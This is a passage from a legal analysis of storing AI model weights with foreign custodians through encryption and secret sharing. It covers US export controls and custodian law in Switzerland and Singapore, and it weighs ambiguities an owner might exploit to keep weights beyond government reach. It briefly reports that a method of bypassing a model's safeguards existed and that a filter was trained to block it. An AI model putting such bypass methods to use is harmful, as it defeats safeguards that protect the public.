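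This is the clearest case under the exclusion, and it already works like a 2-of-2 scheme in which the key is one share and the file is the other. If the owner has deleted every copy at home, the home government needs both the key and the Swiss firm's cooperation to obtain the weights. The Swiss firm can also lock the owner out by refusing to return the file.

### Split keys and lone shares

The law is less clear if the owner splits the key among foreign custodians, because a share of a key may or may not be a "means of decryption". In a 2-of-3 scheme, one share reveals nothing about the key, so the owner can argue that no third party has received the means of decryption. But any two custodians can combine their shares to recover the key, so BIS could argue that the owner has provided the means of decryption in parts. Both readings are inferences, because the definition does not address threshold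 schemes.

The owner's argument is strongest when the foreign custodians can't reach the threshold by themselves, and weakest when all the shares are abroad. In a 3-of-3 scheme with one share in California, for example, the two custodians abroad can't decrypt the file without the owner.

Section 734.19 separately covers the transfer of "access information", such as a decryption key. The owner needs authorisation for this if it would need authorisation to transfer the technology and knows that the transfer will lead to an unauthorised release. A single share releases nothing, but if two custodians rebuild the key in Geneva so that Swiss engineers can work with the weights, that is a release, subject to whatever licence rule applies to weights at the time. An owner could therefore hold its shares abroad lawfully and still need its own government's permission to let foreigners use them there.

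If an owner splits the weights themselves, the legal question is whether a share counts as encrypted data. Secret sharing is not the usual FIPS-approved cipher, but the regulations also allow "equally or more effective cryptographic means", and a lone share reveals nothing about the weights, even to someone with unlimited computing power. The difficulty is again the means of decryption, since the other shares fill that role. The owner might argue instead that a lone share is a string of random numbers and so isn't technology. A regulator would probably look at the whole scheme, since otherwise anyone could avoid export controls by splitting data into shares and sending them separately.

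The owner can avoid much of this doubt by encrypting each share before sending it and keeping the encryption keys at home. Each custodian then holds an ordinary encrypted file. If enough custodians refuse to return their shares, the home government still can't recover the model, because the keys are useless without the shares. However, the custodians can no longer recover the model without the owner, and a government that seized or destroyed the keys could make recovery impossible.

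The exclusion fits computing custody badly. It covers "sending, taking, or storing", and running a model is none of these. A custodian also has to use its share in the computation, so the owner can't encrypt that share with a key that stays in California. The owner could still argue that nobody receives readable weights, but this is an inference from rules that BIS wrote for storage and transmission.

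### Whether weights count as technology

All of this assumes that weights legally count as "technology" or "software". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of a commodity, software or other technology. The regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". Their definition also includes the word "models", but the law firm traces that to at least 1996, long before frontier AI models existed.

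Weights are information needed to run a trained model. If the model is software, its weights seem to be either information required to use it or part of the software. The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes AI models as software programs, but the same rule put weights in a control list category reserved for technology. Mayer Brown notes that the rule did not address whether models themselves are technology.

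Whether weights count as technology or software makes little difference for encrypted storage outside D:5. If they are either, the exclusion can apply. If they are neither, they are information outside the definition of technology, which the regulations don't cover. The classification matters much more for a share in China, where the exclusion is unavailable.

### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

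The January 2025 framework, usually called the Diffusion Rule, was the first attempt to control weights explicitly. It created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Exporting these weights to any user in any country required a licence.

BIS thought that sending an advanced model abroad raised the risk of theft, even when the recipient was trustworthy and the country was an ally with strong export controls. It also accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it allowed foreign storage only under strict security conditions. Officials reviewing licence applications would consider the destination, the model's performance and the security requirements that the recipient had accepted.

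A companion rule extended the control to weights that a company produced abroad using controlled American chips, so an owner could not have avoided the control by training in Singapore. These weights included fine-tuned or compressed versions of listed models.

Encrypted shares might have been exempt, though. The regulations contained the storage exclusion alongside 4E091, with no exception for weights. As the rules were written, an owner could have kept properly encrypted weights in Zurich without that counting as an export, and would have needed a licence only when it gave someone there the means to read them. This is an inference from the text, and it fits poorly with the rule's stated aim of controlling storage abroad.

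Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody had to test the point (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). The entry for weights stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS removed it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also removed the companion rule (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

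Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the control list fall into a residual category called EAR99. Exporters can usually send these items without a licence unless the destination is embargoed or the recipient or use is prohibited. If closed weights are subject to the regulations, EAR99 is now their most likely classification.

### What the Anthropic letters add

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June 2026, which led the company to shut down its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

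Mayer Brown says the letter relied on two powers. One is a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military-intelligence power to require licences for every foreign person worldwide. The letter did not identify what the models were necessary to develop, produce or use, which the definition of technology seems to require.

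The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that Commerce lifted the controls on both models the following Tuesday, after Anthropic agreed to steps against misuse. Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards more than 99% of the time.

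Legion, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order. The controls are gone, but no judge in that case ruled that Commerce lacked the power to impose them.

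A similar letter about weights would in one way have a stronger legal basis, because sending a readable weight file to Zurich is plainly a transmission abroad. Anthropic's customers were using the models remotely, and BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred. Sending an encrypted file is harder for the government to restrict, because BIS's definition of an export excludes it. On the text of that definition, a letter requiring a licence for "exports" would not cover a share that met all four conditions.

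An owner shouldn't rely on that definition staying the same. BIS released the November 2026 rule for public inspection only three days before it took effect. If BIS narrowed the storage exclusion as quickly, custodians abroad would still hold their shares, but the owner might need a licence to send replacements. It might then be unable to cut off a custodian it no longer trusted by issuing new shares to the others.

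### The chips that computing custody needs

A custodian can store a share on ordinary disks, but running a frontier model jointly with other custodians at a useful speed would require accelerator chips, the specialised processors that perform the multiplications in a neural network. A plan for a custodian in a rival state to help run the model would therefore face export controls on chips as well as any on weights.

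On 17 November 2023, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips destined for firms headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever those firms operate. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another section, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the requirement had never stopped applying and that it covers foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

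The Swiss subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company could therefore store an encrypted share in Zurich without an export taking place, but its suppliers would need a licence to send it chips for computing on the share. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

Renting chips is no longer an easy way around this. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives companies headquartered in D:5 countries more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch, cited by The Vanguard USA, estimates that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. A small trial of computing custody could stay below it, but a commercial service might exceed it because joint computation is so slow.

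The legal basis for this newer control is open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to say that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill.

A Chinese custodian might get American chips with a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for chips up to the level of the H200. The custodian could also use Chinese chips, but that may create legal problems for the American owner. Akin describes May 2025 guidance under which using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips may breach US rules, because their makers probably relied on American technology without permission.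 An owner that joined a computation on those chips would need legal advice before sending the first share.

### How Switzerland, Singapore and the UAE rank

The Diffusion Rule divided the world into three tiers. Allies could receive unlimited chips, most other countries faced limits, and countries of concern were blocked (CNA, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*). Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were all in the middle tier. This was a step down for Switzerland, which is in Country Group A:5, the regulations' list of favoured destinations. Singapore is in A:6, a less privileged group.

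The difference between A:5 and A:6 matters when people handle technology in readable form. Under BIS's rules, a foreign company that may lawfully receive a technology can generally share it with regular employees who are nationals only of A:5 countries, if this happens in an A:5 country or the United States. A Swiss engineer at a Dutch custodian would normally qualify. A Singaporean colleague would have to meet further conditions, such as a Dutch security clearance or company screening for close contacts in D:5 countries.

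The tiers ended with the Diffusion Rule, and the three states now differ mainly in their access to chips. The storage column below assumes that the owner meets the exclusion's other conditions.

| State | Tier in the 2025 Diffusion Rule | Storing encrypted weights there | Sending advanced chips there since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Middle | Not an export | No licence required because of the destination |
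| Singapore | Middle | Not an export | Licence required, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States |
| United Arab Emirates | Middle | Not an export | Licence required, unless the deal involves only preapproved entities |
| China | Blocked | An export, if weights are technology or software | Licence required |

Singapore's exemption favours American cloud companies, the custodians that an owner worried about Washington would least want. An American cloud company can bring chips into its Singapore data centre without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports, but an independent Singaporean firm needs approval. When BIS reviews those applications, it considers how well the country's export controls work and how the country cooperates with it on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

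### How much of the owner's refusal is law

Refusing to store shares in China appears to be mostly a choice rather than a legal requirement. The exclusion does not cover a share stored in Beijing, so sending one there is an export if weights count as technology or software. But an export does not automatically require a licence, and the control list no longer has an entry for weights. Under the published rules, an owner could probably send an encrypted share to an ordinary Chinese company that was not on a restricted list and had no prohibited use for it.

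Much depends on the word "ordinary" there. The owner would be choosing the custodian because Beijing could stop it from cooperating with Washington, but Beijing might also require it to give the share to Chinese intelligence. BIS could easily call that an unacceptable risk and require a licence by letter, using the military-intelligence power it used against Anthropic. Asking BIS for advice first would make such a letter more likely.

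US law leaves less room for choice with other D:5 countries. Iran and North Korea are under broad embargoes that would stop almost any custody contract, and sanctions on Russia go well beyond those on China. The chip controls are binding law for computing custody in any D:5 country, though a licence is possible for China.

Outside D:5, an owner can store encrypted weights in countries that are not among the closest US allies, such as Switzerland, Singapore or the UAE, without applying to BIS. The worry that officials will approve only cooperative states therefore applies mainly to computing custody. A storage custodian's willingness to refuse an American request depends on its own country's law and politics.

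## Switzerland as a custodian

Switzerland is an obvious candidate for an owner who wants a friendly custodian that can still refuse the US government, though the country's famous neutrality has little to do with this. Under Swiss law, a company commits a crime if it hands protected material directly to a foreign government without permission. But the Swiss authorities can give that permission, and in 2009, under American pressure, they themselves ordered a bank to hand over client data.

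### What neutrality covers

The legal duties of a neutral state come mainly from the Hague Conventions of 1907 and apply when other states are at war. A neutral state must not join the fighting, give either side troops or weapons, or let either side use its territory for military operations. Any restrictions it places on private arms exports must apply equally to both sides. A permanently neutral state such as Switzerland also stays out of military alliances in peacetime.

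Beyond these duties, neutrality is a matter of policy. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, describes this policy in *Neutrality Initiative*, its page about a recent referendum. It says that neutrality has been part of the constitution since 1848, but that Switzerland still works with other countries on security and may join sanctions.

Neutrality doesn't stop Switzerland from helping foreign prosecutors either. The Swiss parliament, the Bundesversammlung (1975), passed an act to carry out a treaty with the United States on mutual assistance in criminal matters. The Federal Office of Justice handles requests under the treaty. Neutrality also doesn't stop the Swiss intelligence service from working with American ones.

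A peacetime American request for a share therefore raises no question under the law of neutrality. It might during a war between the United States and China, since a Swiss order to hand over a militarily useful model could count as support for one side. No court has tested that argument on model weights, and an owner would be unwise to depend on it.

### Articles 271 and 273 of the Criminal Code

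Switzerland's criminal law is the strongest legal argument for choosing it. Article 271 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) prohibits anyone on Swiss territory from doing the job of a public authority for a foreign state without lawful authority. Helping someone else do so is also a crime. The penalty is up to three years in prison or a fine, and at least one year in prison in serious cases.

Swiss courts enforce this against people who cooperate with the US government. *New Precedent Does Not Provide Clear Guidance On The Boundaries* (Müller, 2021) describes the case of the chairman of an asset management firm that had American clients with possible tax problems. He reported the firm to the US Justice Department, which declined to request the client files through official channels. He then flew to the United States with 109 files on a USB stick and had them handed over. Switzerland's financial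 regulator filed a criminal complaint, and after an initial acquittal the courts fined him 10,000 francs. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 1 November 2021.

Suppose an American court orders a vault company in Zurich to send a share to the FBI. If the company obeyed directly, its managers would risk prosecution on the same grounds as the chairman. The American authorities would have to ask the Federal Office of Justice, and the treaty covers only criminal matters. A government that wanted the model for its own use could not obviously use the treaty to get it. Even in a criminal case, Switzerland can refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty or security. Müller adds that the principle of speciality limits the purposes for which the requesting state may use what it receives through mutual assistance. On paper, the FBI could not obtain a share as evidence and use it to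 rebuild the model.

The protection is much weaker if the owner asks for the share under orders. The Supreme Court held that people may hand over only information they can "freely dispose of" in foreign proceedings. The chairman's files contained other people's secrets, but the share is the owner's own property. A vault that returns a customer's property looks like an ordinary business, even if American officials will then collect it in California. A prosecutor could argue that a custodian who knew about the orders was helping a foreign state, and the 2021 ruling doesn't settle that question.

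A contract might strengthen the custodian's position by giving an independent Swiss trustee a veto over the share's release. The owner could then no longer dispose of the share alone, and the case would look more like the chairman's. This is an inference from the ruling. The veto could also keep a free owner from getting its share back.

Article 273 protects business secrets. It punishes anyone who makes a manufacturing or trade secret available to a foreign authority, organisation or private company. At first sight this covers weights perfectly, but there are three difficulties:

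- The owner can normally consent to disclosure, and a coerced owner can be made to consent.
- Swiss lawyers generally expect the secret to have some connection with the Swiss economy, and an American company's file in a Zurich vault may not have enough of one.
- A lone share reveals nothing about the model, so a court might not regard it as a secret at all.

Article 273 would help most against a vault employee who sold a share to a foreign company or spy without the owner's knowledge.

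The choice of company matters as well as the choice of country. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a provider subject to their jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored. A Swiss firm with a branch in New York could face an American penalty for refusing such an order and a Swiss penalty for obeying it. *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), a statement by the Federal Council (Bundesrat) on government encryption suppliers, warned that Swiss firms with foreign branches can be as problematic for security as foreign firms. An owner would do better with a Swiss-owned vault company that does no business in the United States.

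### Who can lift the ban

The Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht) says Article 271 is meant to protect Swiss sovereignty and the state's monopoly on power. The owner of the data benefits only as a side effect, and the state can waive the protection. Müller notes that a company can apply to the responsible federal department for an exemption, and officials usually handle these applications pragmatically and, if necessary, at short notice.

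The government recently used this power in a dispute with the European Union. New EU rules let prosecutors demand electronic evidence directly from companies that offer services in the EU. The Bundesamt für Justiz (2024), the Federal Office of Justice, said that a Swiss provider that complied would presumably violate Article 271, even if the data sat on a server in Switzerland. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council issued a permit that solved the problem.

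According to Netzwoche's *Schweizer Tech-Dienste dürfen Daten mit europäischen Strafverfolgern teilen* (2026), providers can now apply to the justice ministry for permission to send data directly to EU prosecutors. The only condition is that a competent EU prosecuting authority has ordered the disclosure. A permit lasts up to two years. The arrangement took effect immediately.

Providers must apply for the permits, which don't cover American requests. But the government opened a direct route through the ban without waiting for a permanent agreement with the EU, and it could consider something similar for the United States. The Federal Office of Justice examined the CLOUD Act in a 2021 report. Maurer-Lambrou, in *Switzerland foresees risks in potential US Cloud Act executive agreement*, describes concerns that a deal with Washington could endanger Switzerland's standing under European data-protection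 rules. These concerns give Bern a practical reason to be more careful with American requests than with European ones.

An owner also has some reason to hope that Swiss judges would restrain Swiss officials. The Federal Administrative Court found that the intelligence service's surveillance of radio and cable traffic violated fundamental rights, as Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (2025) reported. The court gave the state five years to bring the system into line with the constitution. A custodian might win a similar case, but the ruling would not restore the secrecy of a share that officials had already copied.

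### Crypto AG

Crypto AG made encryption machines in Switzerland and sold them to governments around the world. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the firm. It exported machines with weakened encryption so that its owners could read messages that customers thought were secret. The BND gave up its share in the firm at the end of 1993.

The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, investigated after journalists obtained a secret American history of the operation. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. The service first collected technical details of the machines so that it could break the encryption itself, and later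 received those details reliably with American consent. The committee regarded this as cooperation between the two countries' services that made the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for what Crypto AG did.

The service also hid its knowledge from the rest of the state. When the federal police investigated the firm in 1994 and 1995, the service told them it had no evidence that foreign agencies were behind the firm. The defence minister at the time didn't know that they were, and none of his successors found out until 2019. According to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the service put its own intelligence gathering and its good relations with the Americans ahead of criminal prosecution, which it had no authority to do.

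The Federal Council gave a milder account in its 2021 statement. It agreed that the intelligence work had been lawful and useful, and that the service should have told its political leaders. It denied any breach of the Hague Convention and said the affair hadn't damaged Swiss foreign policy, since other countries had hardly reacted. Swissinfo quotes the international lawyer Oliver Diggelmann, who sees a clear violation of neutrality, and the political scientist Laurent Goetschel, who thinks the question matters only if the authorities knew.

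The affair gives owners of weights reason to doubt that a custodian would refuse a quiet request from its home government's spies. The committee pointed out that Swiss-based firms benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which is why a foreign agency might want to work through one. A vault in Zurich would attract owners and spies for the same reason. The committee also said that Swiss and foreign intelligence services can still lawfully use a Swiss firm together to gather information about other countries.

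The comparison is limited because Crypto AG sold machines to foreign governments, while a vault would hold a private American company's property. It isn't clear that copying such a share would count as gathering information about a foreign country. The Federal Council has also said it wants criteria for when the intelligence service must tell it about politically important operations and when the Council itself will decide on them. If those criteria work, a minister would have to approve a deal that a few intelligence officers could once make alone, though the company might still never hear of it.

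### The UBS client data

The UBS affair is a better test of open pressure. American prosecutors accused UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, of helping rich Americans hide money from the tax authorities, and threatened to indict it. On 18 February 2009 the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered the bank to hand over data on 250 to 300 clients, who had no chance to have a court decide first. UBS also agreed to pay the United States $780 million, and prosecutors deferred the charges.

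FINMA justified the order by saying that an indictment could have destroyed the bank and badly damaged the Swiss economy. In January 2010 the Federal Administrative Court ruled the order unlawful. In July 2011, more than two years after the American authorities received the data, the Federal Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that the regulator could rely on a general power to avert serious danger.

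They also wanted many more names. In August 2009 the Swiss government agreed to process a request covering about 4,450 accounts. When a court blocked part of the agreement in January 2010, the government took it to parliament, which approved it that June and gave it the force of a treaty, changing the law the court had applied.

The asset manager with the USB stick gave the Americans fewer files than UBS did but was criminally convicted because, unlike UBS, he had no order from a Swiss authority. Article 271 keeps private people from bypassing the state but doesn't prevent the state itself from cooperating.

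A request for one share might never create a crisis on that scale, because Switzerland would have no large bank to save. It would also have less reason to resist, since few Swiss voters would care about a foreign company's model. Washington also has other ways to put pressure on Switzerland. In August 2025 it imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and in November it agreed to lower the rate to 15% in a deal that included Swiss promises to invest in the United States. The Swiss government spent months negotiating over exports such as watches and machinery, and it might give up an encrypted file fairly easily to protect them.

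### Sanctions and the neutrality vote

Switzerland's sanctions on Russia concern a different risk, that Switzerland will refuse to return property to an owner who freely asks for it. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Federal Council at first tried only to stop Russians from using Switzerland to evade EU sanctions. On 28 February it adopted the EU's sanctions. By late November that year, Swiss authorities had frozen about 7.5 billion francs of Russian assets.

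The Federal Council says Switzerland can join sanctions while remaining neutral, and that joining them supports the international order. Russia considers the sanctions a breach of neutrality, according to Business Standard's *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality in constitution*. Under the legal definition, the Swiss government has the better argument, because freezing a bank account isn't military support. Switzerland was stricter about weapons, and in 2022 it refused to let Germany, a friendly neighbour, pass on Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine.

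An American owner has little to fear from Swiss sanctions, because Switzerland is very unlikely to impose them on the United States. A Chinese owner has more reason to worry. If the EU froze the assets of Chinese AI companies, Switzerland would decide whether to do the same, and if it did, the owner might be unable to retrieve a share held in Zurich.

Opponents of the sanctions on Russia tried to take that choice away from the government. Their popular initiative would have put "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution and barred sanctions on states at war, except for UN sanctions and measures to prevent sanctions evasion. It would also have banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. Business Standard reports that Christoph Blocher, a former leader of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, spent 2 million francs on the campaign.

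Voters rejected the initiative on 27 September 2026. Fakti.bg's *Swiss Foreign Minister Ruled Out Rejecting Neutrality After Referendum* gives the result as 70.15% against and 29.85% in favour, on a turnout of 47.06%, with no majority for the initiative in any of the 26 cantons. Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said Switzerland would remain neutral and continue to decide on sanctions case by case, according to The Korea Times' *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation* (2026).

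If the initiative had passed, Switzerland would have become a safer place for Chinese or Russian property. It would have given little protection to an American owner worried about the US government, because the initiative's rules on sanctions and alliances didn't cover requests for evidence or ordinary contacts between intelligence services.

### The surveillance ordinance

Switzerland's reputation for privacy also depends on what the state makes private providers collect. The government has proposed changes to its ordinance on the surveillance of post and telecommunications (VÜPF in German). Digitec's *VÜPF revision* explains that the original draft would have required services with more than 5,000 users to store identifying data, such as IP addresses, and hand them over on request. Services with more than a million users would have had to keep metadata, such as location records, for six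 months.

Parties across the political spectrum opposed the plan. Threema, a messaging service, said it would have to collect more data than its privacy principles allow. Proton, the Geneva company behind Proton Mail, threatened to leave the country. In July 2025 it said it was moving most of its physical infrastructure out of Switzerland, beginning with the servers for its AI assistant. Critics also objected that the government was using an ordinance instead of a law, which voters could have challenged in a referendum. Both chambers of parliament called for a fundamental revision, and the government ordered an impact assessment and promised a second consultation.

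The proposal has survived in reduced form. Watson's *Digitale Gesellschaft bezeichnet Bundesrat als «Geisterfahrer»* describes a leaked draft from February 2026 that would affect fewer companies and leave end-to-end encryption alone, though providers would still have to identify customers and store metadata. Proton and Nym, a provider of private internet connections, again threatened to leave. The government planned to publish the impact assessment by mid-year and then hold the second consultation. The dispute was still unresolved in September, when Zhang's *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry* (2026) described the reforms as a conflict between policing cybercrime and protecting the business of firms like Proton.

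A vault with a handful of corporate customers is unlikely to fall under rules written for communication services with thousands of users. Even if it did, customer records and metadata would reveal who owned the share and when anyone accessed it, but not the share itself. The larger concern is that the companies best at protecting data from governments may move elsewhere. If a custodian moved its servers to Germany, the share would come under German law, so the contract should forbid moving the share without the owner's consent.

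### Storage and computing in Switzerland

Switzerland is a good choice for storage custody when the threat is thieves, corrupt employees or American officials who skip the proper procedure. The technical demands are modest. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, and a share of the weights is about the same size, so it would fit on one ordinary disk. American export rules pose no particular obstacle to an encrypted copy.

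Switzerland would be more likely to delay a determined American government than to refuse it. American officials would probably have to involve the Swiss government, which would take time and could bring publicity, unless they went through the intelligence services or the owner. In a 2-of-3 scheme, a Swiss refusal would work only if a second custodian also refused.

Computing custody is harder, though Switzerland has some capable machines. The Alps supercomputer in Lugano has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with 96 gigabytes of fast memory. Protocols for joint computation often store each parameter as an eight-byte number, so a share of the same trillion-parameter model would take up 8 terabytes, filling the fast memory of about 84 chips, or less than 1% of the machine. But Alps is a public research computer with a queue of scientists, and joint computation is slow, so a commercial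 service would need far more chips than it takes to hold the share in memory.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud computing from data centres in Switzerland but are subject to American orders. A Swiss-owned operator would have to buy its own accelerators, almost certainly from American designers. Switzerland currently needs no licence for them because of its location, but Washington could change that rule. A custodian that only stores the weights can keep refusing American requests for years with a disk in a safe, but one that also provides computing would still need new chips and spare parts from the United States.

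## Singapore as a custodian

Singapore has dependable courts, and its government has working relations with both the United States and China. But it doesn't claim to be neutral, and its police have wide powers to copy data and demand decryption keys.

### Not choosing sides

Singapore's leaders have said for years that they don't want to choose between the United States and China. They mean they will keep useful ties with both and decide each question according to Singapore's own interests. This policy, often called balancing, is not legally binding, so the cabinet could change it without breaking a treaty or amending the constitution.

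Balancing also lets Singapore do things that neutrality would forbid. American ships and aircraft use bases in Singapore under a 1990 agreement that the two governments renewed in 2019. If the United States went to war with China, Singapore would have to decide, based on its interests, whether to let American forces operate from those bases, which a neutral state could not do. In 2022, Singapore imposed financial and export restrictions on Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, without a UN decision requiring them.

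An owner who relies on this policy is therefore guessing what Singapore will want on the day a request for the share arrives.

### The case for Singapore

A rival state might never return a share. Singapore poses about as little of this risk as a foreign custodian can. Companies from many countries bring their disputes to its courts and arbitrators, and since 2015 it has had an international commercial court where foreign judges can sit alongside local ones. If a vault company kept a share after the contract ended, an owner still free to act could expect to win the case and have the judgment enforced.

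The government also has a business reputation to protect. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said in November 2026 that about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently announced new activities there. If Singapore seized one company's file for its own use, the others would have reason to leave. But these companies also give Singapore a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

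Singapore has publicly refused a request from an American president. In 1994 a court sentenced Michael Fay, an American teenager, to six strokes of the cane for vandalism, and Bill Clinton asked for clemency. The government reduced the sentence to four strokes and carried it out, keeping to its own law while conceding something to an important partner. A custodian could not make a similar compromise over its share, because it could not hand over part of the share and still keep the secret.

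Singapore has more than 70 data centres and over 20 undersea cables. Storage custody barely needs them, but they would matter more for computing custody. Even good cables can't eliminate the delay caused by the distance to the other custodians. Zurich is about 10,300 kilometres away, and light in a fibre takes at least 50 milliseconds to get there. If a joint computation needed 1,000 rounds of messages for each token, this delay would add at least 50 seconds per token.

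### What the police can demand

Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code gives investigators two relevant powers, but only when they are investigating an "arrestable offence". Singapore Statutes Online's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010* defines this as an offence for which police may ordinarily arrest someone without a warrant. Police therefore can't use these powers to collect a share merely because the US or another foreign government wants the model.

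*Criminal Procedure Code 2010 s 39*, as published by Lawplayer, lets police search a computer they reasonably suspect contains evidence and copy any data on it, whether or not the data is readable. Police can also change the passwords to keep other people out, which in a 3-of-3 scheme would lock the owner out of its own model.

Section 40 lets police, with an order from the Public Prosecutor, demand decryption information from anyone they reasonably suspect of having it, according to Lawplayer's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010 s 40*. Decryption information includes information "or part thereof" that "enables or facilitates" turning encrypted data back into plain text.

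A share of a key seems to fit this definition, since it is part of what someone needs to decrypt the file. A custodian's lawyer could answer that one share alone facilitates nothing, because every possible key remains equally likely. The lawyer could add that police may demand only what is "necessary to decrypt" data required for the investigation, and that a share they can't combine with another decrypts nothing. The section doesn't mention threshold schemes, so both sides' readings are inferences. The police have the stronger argument if they already hold another share or expect to get one.

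Even on the broadest reading, the power covers only what a person actually has. A vault manager in Singapore can't surrender a share that is in Zurich. The risk is that the owner puts more within reach of Singapore's police than it realises:

| What the owner has in Singapore | What police might obtain | Whether they could read the model |
|---|---|---|
| The encrypted weights and the whole key | Both | Yes |
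| One share of the key in a 2-of-3 scheme | The share, if section 40 covers it | No |
| One share of the weights in a 2-of-3 scheme | A copy, under section 39 | No |
| One share of the weights, and an employee who can log in to a second vault abroad | Possibly both shares | Yes |

The last row follows from a part of section 39 that covers foreign computers. If police lawfully obtain a password in Singapore, they can use it to search a computer abroad that they suspect contains evidence. An AI company that opens a Singapore office should therefore make sure that nobody there can log in to another custodian's systems.

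The basic penalties for a custodian that resists are fairly mild. A company that obstructs a search under section 39 faces a fine of up to S$10,000, and a person who withholds decryption information faces up to three years in prison. The maximum sentence rises to ten years if the encrypted data contains evidence of certain serious offences, including breaches of Singapore's export-control law.

Two other provisions affect the contract with the owner. The first protects anyone who complies with a demand under either section from civil and criminal liability for the resulting loss, so the owner couldn't sue the vault for obeying. Under the second, the court in a section 40 prosecution presumes that someone who once had decryption information still has it unless the evidence shows otherwise, so a custodian that deletes an old share when the owner issues new ones should keep proof of the deletion.

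Official assurances don't necessarily limit these powers. In 2020 ministers told the public that data from TraceTogether, Singapore's COVID-19 app, would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government disclosed that police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code and had done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament restricted police use to serious crimes. An owner would need a similar legal limit in place before it stored any weights there.

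### The pull from Washington

Singapore is not an American treaty ally, but the two countries' armed forces work closely together. Besides the agreement on bases, the countries have a 2005 framework agreement on defence and security, and Singapore has ordered American F-35 fighters. These ties do not oblige Singapore to surrender private data, but they give American officials many things to offer or withhold, and regular meetings where they can raise them.

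Singapore is also an original signatory of Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in December 2025 to build technology supply chains among trusted partners, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United Arab Emirates joined the following month. Signatories undertake to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, though the declaration is not a binding treaty. This would help an owner worried about Chinese theft, but not one worried about the US government.

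Singapore's prosecutions over AI servers show how it can act in line with American interests without formally enforcing American law. The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reports that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, though the government said only about 1% of the company's chips physically arrived there. American investigators were asking whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had obtained restricted chips through Singapore and other countries. In February 2025, after media reports about smuggling, Singapore's police and customs arrested nine people and charged three men with fraud.

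Prosecutors allege that the accused lied to American server makers by naming certain companies as the final users of servers that were meant for someone else. The servers went to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Because the charge is fraud, it doesn't depend on whether the United States still restricts a particular chip.

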